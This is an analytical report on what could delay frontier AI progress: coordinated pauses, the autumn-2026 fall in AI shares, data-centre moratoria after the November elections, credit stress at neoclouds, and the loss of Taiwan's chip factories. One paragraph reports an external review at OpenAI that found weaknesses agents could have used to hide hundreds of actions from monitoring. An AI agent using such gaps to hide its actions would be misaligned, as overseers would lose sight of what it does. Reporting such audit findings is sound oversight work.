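A laboratory that paused alone would fall behind its competitors without making the world safer, according to Fudan University's account of one proposal for a pause. The proposal therefore asks leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, under verification. Anthropic once promised to pause if its models became more capable than it could control, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors that safety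 measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors.

The pauses of 2026 show that companies will accept some loss, but only a small one so far. Amodei proposes putting the rules into law, because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone. American law would not bind other countries, however. If China is six and a half months behind, as 80,000 Hours estimates, an American halt of that length would use up most of the lead. China might take somewhat longer to catch up, since its companies would have no new American models to learn from.

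Supporters of a treaty reply that China has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety startup, thinks it is too early to give up on an agreement. Fear of a rival is also a weaker argument against a halt that both countries join, because neither would give up its position, though the argument remains strong if either country could secretly break the halt.

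A halt can also lose much of its effect once it ends. If every AI company stopped research and training for a year but kept installing chips, they would end the halt with five times the compute and the same methods. Effective compute would have grown 15-fold in an ordinary year, so they would be only about five months behind where they would otherwise have been. If they had stopped only training and continued research on methods, they would be behind by little more than the time it takes to train a model.

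The first models after such a halt could be a much bigger jump than people were used to, with no intermediate models to learn from. A treaty could prevent this by also limiting new chips, or by raising the permitted compute in small steps as the halt ends. A year of safety research would be worth something even if the halt delayed superintelligence by only five months. Amodei's case depends on how researchers would use the time, since he expects today's models to teach them a great deal about building safer ones.

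Verification is the hardest of the three problems, because even the voluntary pauses are difficult to check. The critic at techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see pretraining begin. The critic still believes the company delayed something, because on 26 October it disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. The critic also says Anthropic kept its products on schedule, releasing new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

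Evaluators inside the companies would help. Anthropic has begun to admit them, and METR and Redwood Research have carried out a pilot review at OpenAI. The reviewers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. Evaluators can evidently find weaknesses that a company has missed, but they need continuing access to confirm that the company has fixed them.

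Countries can verify each other's compute more easily than their research, because large data centres use a lot of electricity and few companies make the chips. A researcher can work on a better method without a large data centre or many chips, at least until it has to be tested at scale. Governments could watch the leading researchers and forbid publication, which would stop much of the open work, but a secret project with a few dozen people would be hard to find. If Byrnes is right that superintelligence needs only a new idea and a handful of chips, a treaty of this kind would fail to stop the research that leads to it.

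### Whether a crash would open the way to restrictions

Porter thought a slump could give supporters of a pause an opportunity, and Remmelt has argued this at greater length. As investors left and the press turned hostile, AI executives would lose political influence. Artists, environmentalists and workers with complaints against the companies could then join people worried about safety in demanding limits on compute, rules on the use of data and legal liability for products. Remmelt admits that rules aimed at AGI would be harder to pass, because after a crash the public would doubt that AGI was possible.

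In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht considers that doubt a serious problem for safety policy. People who work on catastrophic risks have built their reputations by predicting faster progress than others expected, and many voters and politicians would take a crash as proof that those predictions were wrong. Leicht expects populist measures against AI companies to become more attractive and measures against catastrophic risks less so. Like Todd, he expects progress to continue through a crash because companies have already committed to buying compute.

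Remmelt and Leicht mostly agree on what would happen but disagree on whether it would help. Limits on data or on new data centres might slow AI whatever their supporters' motives. But a treaty that restricts research would require governments to prevent something that most people would no longer believe in after a crash. It would also have to deal with a large stock of cheap chips, because a law that only stopped companies from adding more would leave the existing ones available for experiments.

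Calls for a halt grew in 2026 during a boom. Security incidents and rapid progress had made the danger easier to believe in, but the companies still had the money and influence to oppose strict rules. A crash would weaken both the companies and the belief in danger. A treaty might therefore have its best chance if a crash came soon after a serious incident, while people still remembered what the models had done.

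## The fall in AI shares and the data-centre votes of autumn 2026

American voters and investors both turned against building AI data centres in November 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI restarted training. On 3 November, several states elected governors who had promised to halt new construction. AI shares fell sharply two days later and fell further later in the month. By early December, the main share indexes had recovered about half of the loss. These events are too recent to have affected AI models, but the early steps of the argument in *Finance and AI Timelines*, that share prices affect what investors demand and that those demands affect spending, can now be tested.

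### From the October record to early December

The S&P 500 reached a record on 6 October, and the Nasdaq Composite, which has a larger share of technology companies, peaked in the same month. The first sharp fall came on 30 October, when the Nasdaq lost 2.9%. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes this partly to the spending plans that the largest technology companies had just announced and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

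Shares rose the day after the elections, but on 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its largest one-day drop since the tariffs of April 2025, and the Nasdaq fell 5.5%. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reports that the chip companies AMD and Nvidia lost 17.3% and 9.3%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost between 2% and 4%. Investors evidently thought a slowdown in data-centre building would hurt the companies that sell chips more than the companies that buy them.

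The Nasdaq was then 11.9% below its record, which puts the record at about 27,600.

| Close on | Nasdaq Composite | Below its record | S&P 500 | Below its record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | 24,315 | 11.9% | 7,354 | 5.9% |
| 13 November | 25,136 | 8.9% | 7,562 | 3.3% |
| 20 November | 22,618 | 18.0% | 6,910 | 11.6% |
| 27 November | 24,130 | 12.6% | 7,298 | 6.7% |
| 1 December | 24,800 | 10.1% | 7,404 | 5.3% |

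By 13 November the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 had each regained more than half of what they lost on the 5th. The larger fall came the following week, when the Nasdaq lost 10% and the S&P 500 lost 8.6%, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026). La Nación calls this the S&P 500's worst week in more than 18 months. IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026) calls it the worst since March 2020 for the Nasdaq 100, a narrower index of large companies.

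The elections explain the first fall better than the second. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, points to high interest rates, doubts about how companies finance AI, and turmoil at Nvidia, whose chief executive resigned and then returned. Traders also expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again in December, according to the Korea Times' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). The wider economy was doing well, so this was not the recession that many advocates of delay had imagined.

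Nor was it yet the crash that Mowshowitz gave a 25% chance, since he meant a 20% fall that lasts six months.

Anthropic sold its shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, in the middle of the worst week. It raised $91 billion, according to The Standard, and Croucher calls the sale the largest flotation in history. That sum would buy nearly 2.3 million H100 equivalents at *AI 2027*'s price of about $40,000 each, almost as many as the leading company in the scenario owned. Anthropic's shares soon fell below their offer price of $83, so it might have raised less if it had waited another week. But they had reached $110.76 by 1 December, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Investors who doubted the AI boom in general still gave one frontier company more money than its reported annual revenue.

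### What happened to spending plans

In October five companies expected to spend up to $828 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $145 billion for Meta and up to $88 billion for SpaceX, which owns xAI. Most of the year had passed by the time shares fell, so the falls could hardly change that total. Plans for 2027 and later are a better test of whether the falls affect spending.

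Forecasters still expected spending to grow. The rating agency Moody's put it at more than $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027*. Moody's counts Oracle and CoreWeave but not SpaceX, so its 2026 figure isn't a cut from $828 billion. On 11 November Morgan Stanley called the fall in AI shares an overreaction and kept its forecasts for the hyperscalers at $1.6 trillion in 2028 and $1.8 trillion in 2029, The Tribune reports.

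Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology shares, changed his mind more. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, quotes him as still expecting more than $1 trillion of spending in 2027, but much slower growth in 2028. He now thinks growth will peak in 2027, rather than in 2028 or 2029 as he previously thought.

Companies' statements and actions after the elections also suggest that they meant to keep building. On 1 December, Amazon set out to borrow another $13 billion, and Nvidia's finance chief said the company's growth plans were intact. trend.at's *US-Börsen* (2026) mentions a media report of ambitious revenue and investment plans at OpenAI. None of these is a revised budget, though. Much better evidence will come in January and February, when large technology companies publish results and usually discuss their spending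 for the new year.

Companies would also find it hard to cut spending quickly. Moody's counts about $2.8 trillion of commitments at five hyperscalers, most of which don't appear in its measure of their debt. About $1 trillion of that is for data-centre leases that have not yet started. These contracts protect the growth of compute for the next year or two, much as Todd expected, but they will leave the companies with huge bills if customers don't appear.

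Morgan Stanley's forecast implies a marked slowdown even without a crash, with spending rising only 12.5% between 2028 and 2029. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as the year before, purchases of new compute would grow about 1.6-fold in 2029. The same calculation gives 2.6-fold for 2026, when spending by the four largest companies rose 84% on Kiplinger's figures. The logarithmic growth rate would therefore fall by about half, as in the earlier worked example of a lasting fall. The bank forecasts this slowdown even though it thinks investors have overreacted.

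### Who could still borrow

A company's free cash flow is the cash its business brings in minus its capital spending. Five companies together planned to spend $828 billion, and in the third quarter free cash flow was negative at all of them except Microsoft. The European Central Bank found that free cash flow had turned negative in 2026 for most American hyperscalers, which now fill the gap with debt, some of it off their balance sheets, according to Croucher. The bank also said that their earnings had so far roughly kept up with expectations. The companies are profitable and have chosen to spend more cash than their businesses bring in, and they could stop doing so.

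Neoclouds don't have that choice, because they have no revenue from a search engine or online shop to pay for their chips. They had been under pressure since October. Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 reached almost 18% on 25 November. A bond's yield is the return to someone who buys it at its current price, so it rises as the price falls. CoreWeave still pays the original rate on these bonds, and its existing data centres did not become more expensive to run, but new lenders would compare its offer with that 18%.

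If a chip and its share of the data centre cost $40,000, borrowing that sum at 18% costs $7,200 a year in interest, or 82 cents for every hour the chip runs. The US government, which pays close to 5% on its ten-year debt, would pay about 23 cents. A neocloud must earn the difference from customers while newer chips push down the price of renting old ones. At these rates, it probably can't expand by borrowing alone.

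Lenders also became more nervous about the strong companies. The cost of insuring debt against default hit records for Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX as well as CoreWeave. Yet Amazon's shares rose on the day it announced its $13 billion loan. The notes are convertible, meaning lenders can exchange them for shares, so they may have been easier to sell than ordinary bonds.

A smaller company could still raise money if it had the right customer. Hut 8, which leases out data-centre capacity, agreed a $7.2 billion lease with a developer of frontier AI models in early December, and its shares rose 15%. This fits Morgan Stanley's expectation that lenders would look more closely at the tenant, the reliability of the site's power and the protections in the contract.

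If neoclouds stop growing, AI developers will have to rent more from the hyperscalers, several of which build rival models. The credit squeeze may therefore affect who controls the compute more than it reduces the total.

### What voters and governors decided

The ballot measures on data centres were local. The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) reports at least 41 measures, 21 of them in Ohio, across 38 places in ten states, and reports that voters approved nearly every moratorium. Stock and Thornton (2026), in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States*, cite a count of 46 measures that had passed or were on track to pass, at least 17 of which ban large data centres outright. The first count was probably incomplete, unless the two sources define a measure differently.

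A developer can avoid a local ban by building in the next county, but a governor is harder to avoid, because governors appoint utility regulators and often control the offices that issue environmental permits. Many newspapers therefore paid more attention to a state-level figure, and some exaggerated it. A column in The Indian Express claims that governors in nine states were "stalling 41 per cent of the US data-centre pipeline".

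Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, used data from Cleanview, a company that tracks data-centre projects, and found 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity in nine states where the governor or governor-elect had imposed or promised a pause. Most of these states had no pause in force after the election, and the new governors' plans vary widely. Thomas criticises much of the early coverage as misleading and expects temporary pauses and new rules rather than an end to the boom. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* counts 12 states because it includes candidates who were leading but not yet declared winners when it was published.

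Texas accounts for 88.4 of the 158.6 gigawatts, and it shows how uncertain a pause can be. In August the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection and paused new connections in the meantime. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres as well. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a scam and predicted that he would lift the pause straight after the election (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*).

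The permit pause was incomplete from the start. In October campaigners noticed that the agency was still approving some construction permits, and the agency then shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Abbott lost the election, and ten days later his office told the agency that the grid operator had gathered the information it needed. The agency had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, eight weeks after it was supposed to stop. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre.

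Hinojosa takes office in January and has promised a moratorium that lasts until the legislature passes laws to protect Texans. Republicans hold the state Senate by 19 seats to 12, so the two parties would have to agree on those laws, and the moratorium could continue for as long as they don't. The investment bank TD Cowen thinks Abbott's late rush of permits will make Hinojosa's supporters demand a stricter policy, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*. Developers who hurried to get permits in November may therefore have made conditions worse for later applicants.

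After Texas, Ohio and Georgia have the most data-centre capacity that developers have announced but not begun to build, with 21.9 and 20.2 gigawatts. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants to halt projects until they meet conditions such as supplying their own energy. She hasn't said whether she would do this by executive order, and Republicans control both chambers of the legislature. Georgia's incoming governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wants to pause all new data-centre construction. She has a better chance than Acton of getting her way, because her party also won a majority on the commission that sets the terms on which the main utility serves data centres.

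A national moratorium is much less likely. In June 2026 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards against the dangers of AI. NDTV reports that the bill went to committee and has not become law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump can veto bills and has been trying to speed up construction. The investor Ritesh Malik told NDTV he did not expect sweeping federal laws before 2029.

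Leicht predicted that a crash would make populist measures against AI companies more attractive. In 2026 the measures came before the fall in AI shares and helped cause it. Voters also acted during a boom, mostly out of concern about electricity bills, water and their neighbourhoods. Their opposition therefore doesn't depend on AI falling short of expectations, and it may continue even if share prices recover.

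### How much delay the limits could cause

The pledges apply to new construction. Thomas counts 56.7 gigawatts of capacity already under construction across the country and considers it less exposed. At *AI 2027*'s figure of 800 watts per H100 equivalent, this would power about 71 million H100 equivalents, or 28 networks the size of the one in the scenario. Not all of it will go to AI, but companies that get these sites can keep training bigger models for some time. Praveen Agrawal, an executive at the bank OakNorth, told NDTV that capacity under construction should keep model upgrades on schedule through 2028 and that the risk was to projects planned for later.

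Banks disagree about the size of the effect on 2028. UBS puts 30% of that year's planned American additions at risk. Morgan Stanley has moved 20% of its projected 2028 capacity to 2029, mainly because of Texas and Ohio. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the capacity UBS considers at risk may still arrive on time. Ives thinks at least 10% of planned AI data centres in the United States will never be built and up to another 20% will face a much longer approval process. All three have clients who trade in this market, so none is neutral.

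To turn these figures into delays, suppose AI compute would otherwise have doubled during 2028. Half of the year-end total would then be new, so losing a fifth of the additions would leave the total 10% short.

| Share of 2028 additions that does not arrive in time | Shortfall at the end of 2028 | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as Morgan Stanley expects | 10% | 1.8 months |
| 30%, if everything UBS considers at risk is late | 15% | 2.8 months |
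| 41%, if all nine states in Thomas's count stop everything | 20.5% | 4 months |

The last two rows are too high because they treat all AI compute as American. Companies could also reduce the delay by building abroad, but that would put more of the chips under other governments' control. On the day after the elections, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said every hyperscaler was now considering whether it needed to build outside the United States.

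The votes look like a small, one-time setback to compute growth if the states write their rules in 2027 and construction resumes. The harm would be greater if the pauses lasted for years or spread to more states. As in the earlier worked example with a two-year lag, near goals would still be reached on time, but distant ones would be reached late.

A credit squeeze could take effect sooner than the building limits, and it could affect even sites that already have permits. Buildings under construction still need chips, which make up much of the cost. At *AI 2027*'s price of $50 billion per gigawatt, 56.7 gigawatts of AI data centres would cost about $2.8 trillion, including chips and buildings. The governors can't stop that capacity from opening, but part of it could stay empty if lenders don't finance the chips.

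### Whether rich companies or governments would replace the money

Porter expected rich companies, or governments if necessary, to keep frontier research going after a crash. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 was too mild to require a rescue, but it produced some evidence on who could afford one.

The six companies in the Moody's forecast generated $644 billion of cash, after dividends, in the year to June. They could in principle spend that much even if lenders refused them new money. That is about a fifth less than the $800 billion their spending was expected to exceed in 2026, and 36% less than the $1 trillion forecast for 2027. On the same assumptions as in the table, one year of spending at that level would set AI compute back three to four months. This supports Porter, although to spend the full amount the companies would have to stop buying back shares and find another way to repay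 old debts.

It supports him less if the credit shortage lasts. If spending stayed at $644 billion until 2028, it would be only 40% of Morgan Stanley's forecast for that year, and the gap would keep growing. The cash is also unevenly spread, and a company like CoreWeave has hardly any of it.

A rescue of the weaker companies looks less certain than Porter supposed. Nvidia is the closest thing the industry has to a wealthy backer, because it has invested in its own customers and guaranteed loans for their data centres. After the fall, it said it would be "disciplined and selective" about such support. The European Central Bank has warned that AI companies are tied together by mutual commitments and shared ownership. If a neocloud fails, Nvidia loses a customer and may also lose its investment, so the same shock would hit the companies best placed to organise a rescue.

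Anthropic instead raised money on the stock market, an option Porter did not mention, so it did not need venture capital to survive or a hyperscaler to take it over. But its public shareholders can sell at any time and will see its accounts every quarter. If they turn against it, they could press for profits in the way *Finance and AI Timelines* described.

A government rescue would face political obstacles that were less visible in April 2025. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by NDTV, 73% of Americans thought technology companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society, and 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to workers. The majority in the next Congress, which would have to approve large new spending, was elected partly because of opposition to the industry. Congress might still approve the spending out of fear of China, as Porter argued, and the military could pay for some research out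 of its existing budget. But legislators would probably attach conditions to a general rescue, and some of them care more about imposing those conditions than about developing AI.

### What investors seem to believe

*Finance and AI Timelines* assumed that investors expect useful AI rather than transformative AI. The autumn sell-off gives this some support. Investors sold because they doubted that AI companies would earn enough to justify their spending, a doubt they could have about any business. By December the S&P 500 was trading at about 17 times its companies' expected yearly earnings, the lowest ratio since 2023, even though technology companies made up more than half of the index. Few investors who expected those companies to own a superintelligence within a few years would have sold at that price.

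Even firm believers in transformative AI could have sold shares on 5 November in response to a delay, so the size of the fall is weaker evidence of lost confidence in the technology than it looks. At a discount rate of 10% a year, AI companies would be worth about 9% less if all their future profits arrived a year later. The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% that day.

Interest rates are also an unclear measure of expectations about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that people who expect transformative AI should push long-term rates up, and the yield on ten-year government debt was near 5% in November. But inflation was accelerating and the Federal Reserve was raising rates, which is enough to explain a high yield without any beliefs about AI.

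The post's next premise, that a market shock makes investors demand profit, had more support than in 2025. Shares in the server maker Dell fell 7.2% on 25 November, although it had raised its forecasts for the third time that year. Shares in its rival HPE had fallen 16.3% the day before, also after it raised its outlook. Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners argued that slower AI spending would free up cash and prolong the boom. Still, no frontier company is known to have moved researchers into product work in response to the market shock.

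### Forecasts and technical claims since the fall

Few people have published a new date for superintelligence in response to the falls in AI shares. On 21 November the LessWrong user Pretentious Penguin (2026) asked, in *How likely is financial market skepticism to substantially delay ASI?*, whether investors might refuse to pay for the compute superintelligence needs even if continued investment would produce it in one to five years. The AI Futures Project's medians can't be used to answer this, because since August the project has based them on progress as fast as is technically feasible.

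Most of those who did comment expected a limited effect. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured told NDTV that safety research and regulation would slow frontier models "marginally", and Malik thought the new Congress would change the terms of the race but not stop it. Croucher argued that AI could thrive even if many of the companies financing it failed, just as the internet thrived after 2000. He warned that the damage would be much deeper if falling share prices led to unpaid debts.

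There was also striking technical news in the same weeks, and new results in mathematics partly prompted the LessWrong question. In early December Anthropic claimed that its models had found a theoretical way to solve hard mathematical problems that some encryption depends on. Head Topics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery* adds that nobody can currently use the findings for a practical attack. Anthropic's claim remains unverified, and the company had a share price to defend at the time.

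Even if the claim is correct, it is weak evidence about whether money matters, because companies had bought the chips and paid for the research behind these results well before investors lost confidence.

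## What the loss of Taiwan's chip factories would do

A war over Taiwan could leave AI companies with plenty of money but few chips to buy. After a financial crash, by contrast, the chip factories are still there, and companies can order again as soon as somebody lends them the money. No war over Taiwan has happened, so the evidence consists of production figures, war games and forecasts.

### What Taiwan makes

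An AI chip needs logic dies, which are the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory, joined in one module by advanced packaging. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for Nvidia and other designers, produces about 90% of the world's advanced dies, according to Epoch AI. It also has more than 90% of the market for the main packaging method used in AI chips, according to TVBS News. All of TSMC's advanced packaging happens in Asia, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, so even a die from its American factory has to be sent to Taiwan for packaging before anyone can use it.

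Packaging would probably run short before dies did. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used about 12% of the advanced dies made for 2025, but more than 90% of the advanced packaging and memory. Most of the other dies went into phones, computers and ordinary servers, and in an emergency governments could reserve that production capacity for AI. TSMC's competitors make roughly a tenth of the world's advanced dies. Together with TSMC's American factory, they might cover what AI used in 2025, though AI uses more now. But designers would first have to adapt their chips to a competitor's process, and would then have almost nowhere to package them.

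Since late 2024, TSMC's first factory in Arizona has made 4-nanometre chips, the generation that includes Nvidia's Blackwell. A second should start making newer 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, and a third should follow by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on a fifth on 4 December 2026.

Published figures don't show how much of Taiwan's output Arizona could replace. AMD has shipped millions of server processors from there, and Apple expects more than 100 million chips in 2026. But Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* notes that chip counts are a poor measure of capacity, since a silicon wafer holds many small chips or a few large ones. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said American factories supplied less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips America uses, and he expects that share to reach 40% and then 50%.

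TSMC's existing plants in Japan and China make older types of chip. Its factory in Germany should open in 2027 and a second one in Japan in 2028, according to UA.News' *TSMC отримала рекордні 5,1 млрд доларів субсидій*.

### How long replacement would take

TSMC broke ground in Arizona in 2021 and took more than three years to reach volume production, even with help from its own engineers and an intact headquarters. Its finance chief said in January 2026 that even an accelerated transfer of its newest technology abroad would take at least a year (The Business Times' *TSMC eyes smaller tech gap between US and Taiwan chipmaking fabs*).

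More money would not make rebuilding much faster. According to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026), TSMC is already building 25 chip and packaging plants at once, up from the five or six it used to add. Thirteen of them are in Taiwan, and the company still can't meet demand.

The LessWrong post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two estimates of how long recovery would take. One report estimates that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, while a gloomier discussion predicts that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The estimates aren't directly comparable, because a rival could match TSMC's technology long before it matched its output. The history of chip factories in Arizona suggests that matching the output would take longer than 20 months,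 but 15 years is hard to believe if the factories in America and South Korea survive.

The effect would depend heavily on TSMC's engineers, since much of the company's advantage reportedly lies in what a small number of people know. Engineers who escaped could help build factories elsewhere. China would probably struggle to run the factories if it captured them. *DeepSeek and Taiwan*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the engineers would flee and that America, the Netherlands and Japan would cut off support for the factories' foreign machines.

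A blockade could also stop exports without damaging the factories. Supply might then return within months of a settlement, so the interruption could be far shorter than one caused by an invasion.

### The chips that already exist

Losing the factories would cut off the supply of new chips, but the chips already in data centres would keep working. Epoch AI estimates that packaging happens about eight weeks before a chip ships, so chips that had already left Taiwan would keep arriving for a couple of months, while any still waiting for packaging would be stuck.

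The installed stock of AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and has grown a great deal since. AI companies could keep training and running models at about their current scale for as long as these chips worked.

Sources disagree about how long existing AI chips would keep working. *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article in Tom's Hardware, quotes a specialist at Alphabet who gives heavily used chips one to three years, but the publication could not verify the person's identity. The blogger Sean Goedecke has collected evidence that chips last longer. Google claims to have eight-year-old AI chips running at full capacity, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which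 Nvidia introduced in 2020. Someone who claimed to be familiar with an academic cluster reported that less than 20% of its chips had failed in six years.

The cloud companies have a reason to prefer long estimates of a chip's useful life, because spreading its cost over more years raises their reported profits. By 2023 the three largest had settled on six years for their servers (SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation*). Fortune's *What happens to old AI chips* (2025) reports that the investor Michael Burry calls stretching estimates in this way a common form of fraud.

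But Burry's complaint is about what old chips will earn when better ones are on sale, and in a war there might be no better ones. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) likewise attributes the retirement of working chips to the arrival of more efficient ones. Epoch AI found that developers stopped using recent chip designs for the largest training runs a median of 3.9 years after release. If no new chips arrived, developers would have little reason to stop using the old ones, and the stock would shrink only as chips broke down.

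If a fifth of the chips fail over six years, a two-year halt in production would shrink the stock by about 7%. The loss would be larger if every chip failed at three years old. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so about 38% of it is more than a year old and would be gone after two years. If compute grows fivefold a year, that loss equals less than four months of growth.

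### A two-year stop

Suppose no new AI chips arrive for two years, and that effective compute would otherwise have grown 15-fold a year, as in the earlier estimates (fivefold from compute and threefold from methods). Suppose also that no chips fail, and that each company keeps its share of the chips and divides that share between training and experiments as before. The delay is how far effective compute has fallen behind its old path after the two years.

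| Methods during the stop | Total gain from methods | Delay after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement, because progress comes only from more compute | None | 24 months |
| People do the research with a fixed number of experiments | 3.1 to 4.3-fold | 18–19 months |
| Methods keep improving threefold a year | 9-fold | 14 months |
| AI replaces all human researchers on the first day | 4.9 to 14-fold | 12–17 months |
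| AI had already raised the yearly gain to 60-fold, and it stays there | 3,600-fold | 7 months |

The ranges use the lower and higher estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find (λ/β of 0.95 and 1.89, with λ at 1). In the fourth row, labour makes up two thirds of research effort. The last row compares the stop with a path on which effective compute would have grown 300-fold a year. The delay is small only if AI research is already much faster than today when the stop begins.

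These delays grow if production recovers slowly. If compute grows at half its old logarithmic rate for two more years, a company that depends on compute alone ends up three years behind, while one whose methods also improve threefold a year throughout ends up about 21 months behind. If rebuilding takes five years instead of two, all the delays are longer, and it matters much more whether people or AI do the research.

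The effect of a war also depends on when it happens. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that factories started now will affect AI over the next decade but not before 2028, so a fast takeoff would use chips from existing factories. A war after the takeoff, like a late crash, would not change when superintelligence arrives.

### How likely a war is

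*Taiwan war timelines* reports that Manifold, a play-money prediction market, at the time gave an invasion of Taiwan a chance of about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The author thought 22% was a bit high and had bet against it. Other markets gave a more limited conflict a higher chance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, reports that many analysts see at least a 10% chance of an invasion within a decade.

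American officials now consider an invasion before 2028 unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). China's military preparations are behind schedule, and its leaders hope that Taiwan's 2028 election will produce a government they like better. If Taiwan's ruling party wins again, China may consider force. Liu (2026) argues in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* that observers exaggerate the danger and that talk of an invasion in 2027 causes needless panic.

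If 2027 passes peacefully, Manifold's figures imply about a 19% chance of conflict in 2028 or 2029. For someone who expects superintelligence in the 2030s, a 19% chance of a 21-month delay pushes the average arrival date back by four months.

There are almost no forecasts of AI dates in the event of a war. *Taiwan war timelines* criticizes the AI Futures Project's forecasts for not mentioning a conflict, and asks for someone to model one. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the*, an amateur scenario on LessWrong, assumed that Taiwan's factories would be destroyed in March or November 2026. Both dates have passed without a war.

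AI could itself give China a reason to attack Taiwan. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a war game about competition over AI. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the main reason for China's moves against Taiwan, and China seized TSMC's factories, though players risk much less than real governments do. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* argues that if AI were about to give America alone an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy the factories, which it could do with missiles instead of an invasion. If this is right, the danger of an attack rises as superintelligence gets closer.

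### Who would gain

*Superintelligence Strategy* expects an invasion to damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because the West would lose its supply of new chips while China kept its own factories. *Taiwan war timelines* is less sure, because China also uses foreign chips, and America would almost certainly stop selling them and crack down on smuggling.

The existing stock of AI chips would favour America for some time. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the American stock froze, China would have to double its own almost three times to catch up. At one doubling a year, that would take nearly three years, which is longer than the two-year stop but shorter than many of the estimates for rebuilding. America might therefore keep its lead through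 a short war but could lose it if the interruption were long.

### Wartime AI programmes

War might also make governments spend far more on AI. A question on Manifold, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, asks whether the boost from military research would outweigh the damage to chip supplies. One commenter expected the war to be too short for that to happen. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that leaders might start taking AGI seriously during the fighting and set up secret programmes like the Manhattan Project.

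Such a programme could not buy many new chips, but it could take existing ones from other users. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or at most 11% of the world's stock, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A programme that took over half of America's AI compute would have about three times OpenAI's share. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase equals about nine months of growth, and the government could do it only once. It would make up only part of the delay from a two-year stop, unless the programme also found better methods much faster than private companies do.

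The armed forces might also want the chips for other work. In a war they would need results within months, so software that guides drones or finds targets would probably seem more urgent than a larger general model. Some of that research could help general AI, but the chips used for it would not be available for frontier training.

*Taiwan war timelines* also predicts attacks on chip factories and data centres, and little room for safety research, if governments come to see AI as decisive. Such sabotage could delay AGI significantly, because it would destroy chips that nobody could replace until the factories were rebuilt. Even the assumption that research continues at its present scale would then be wrong.
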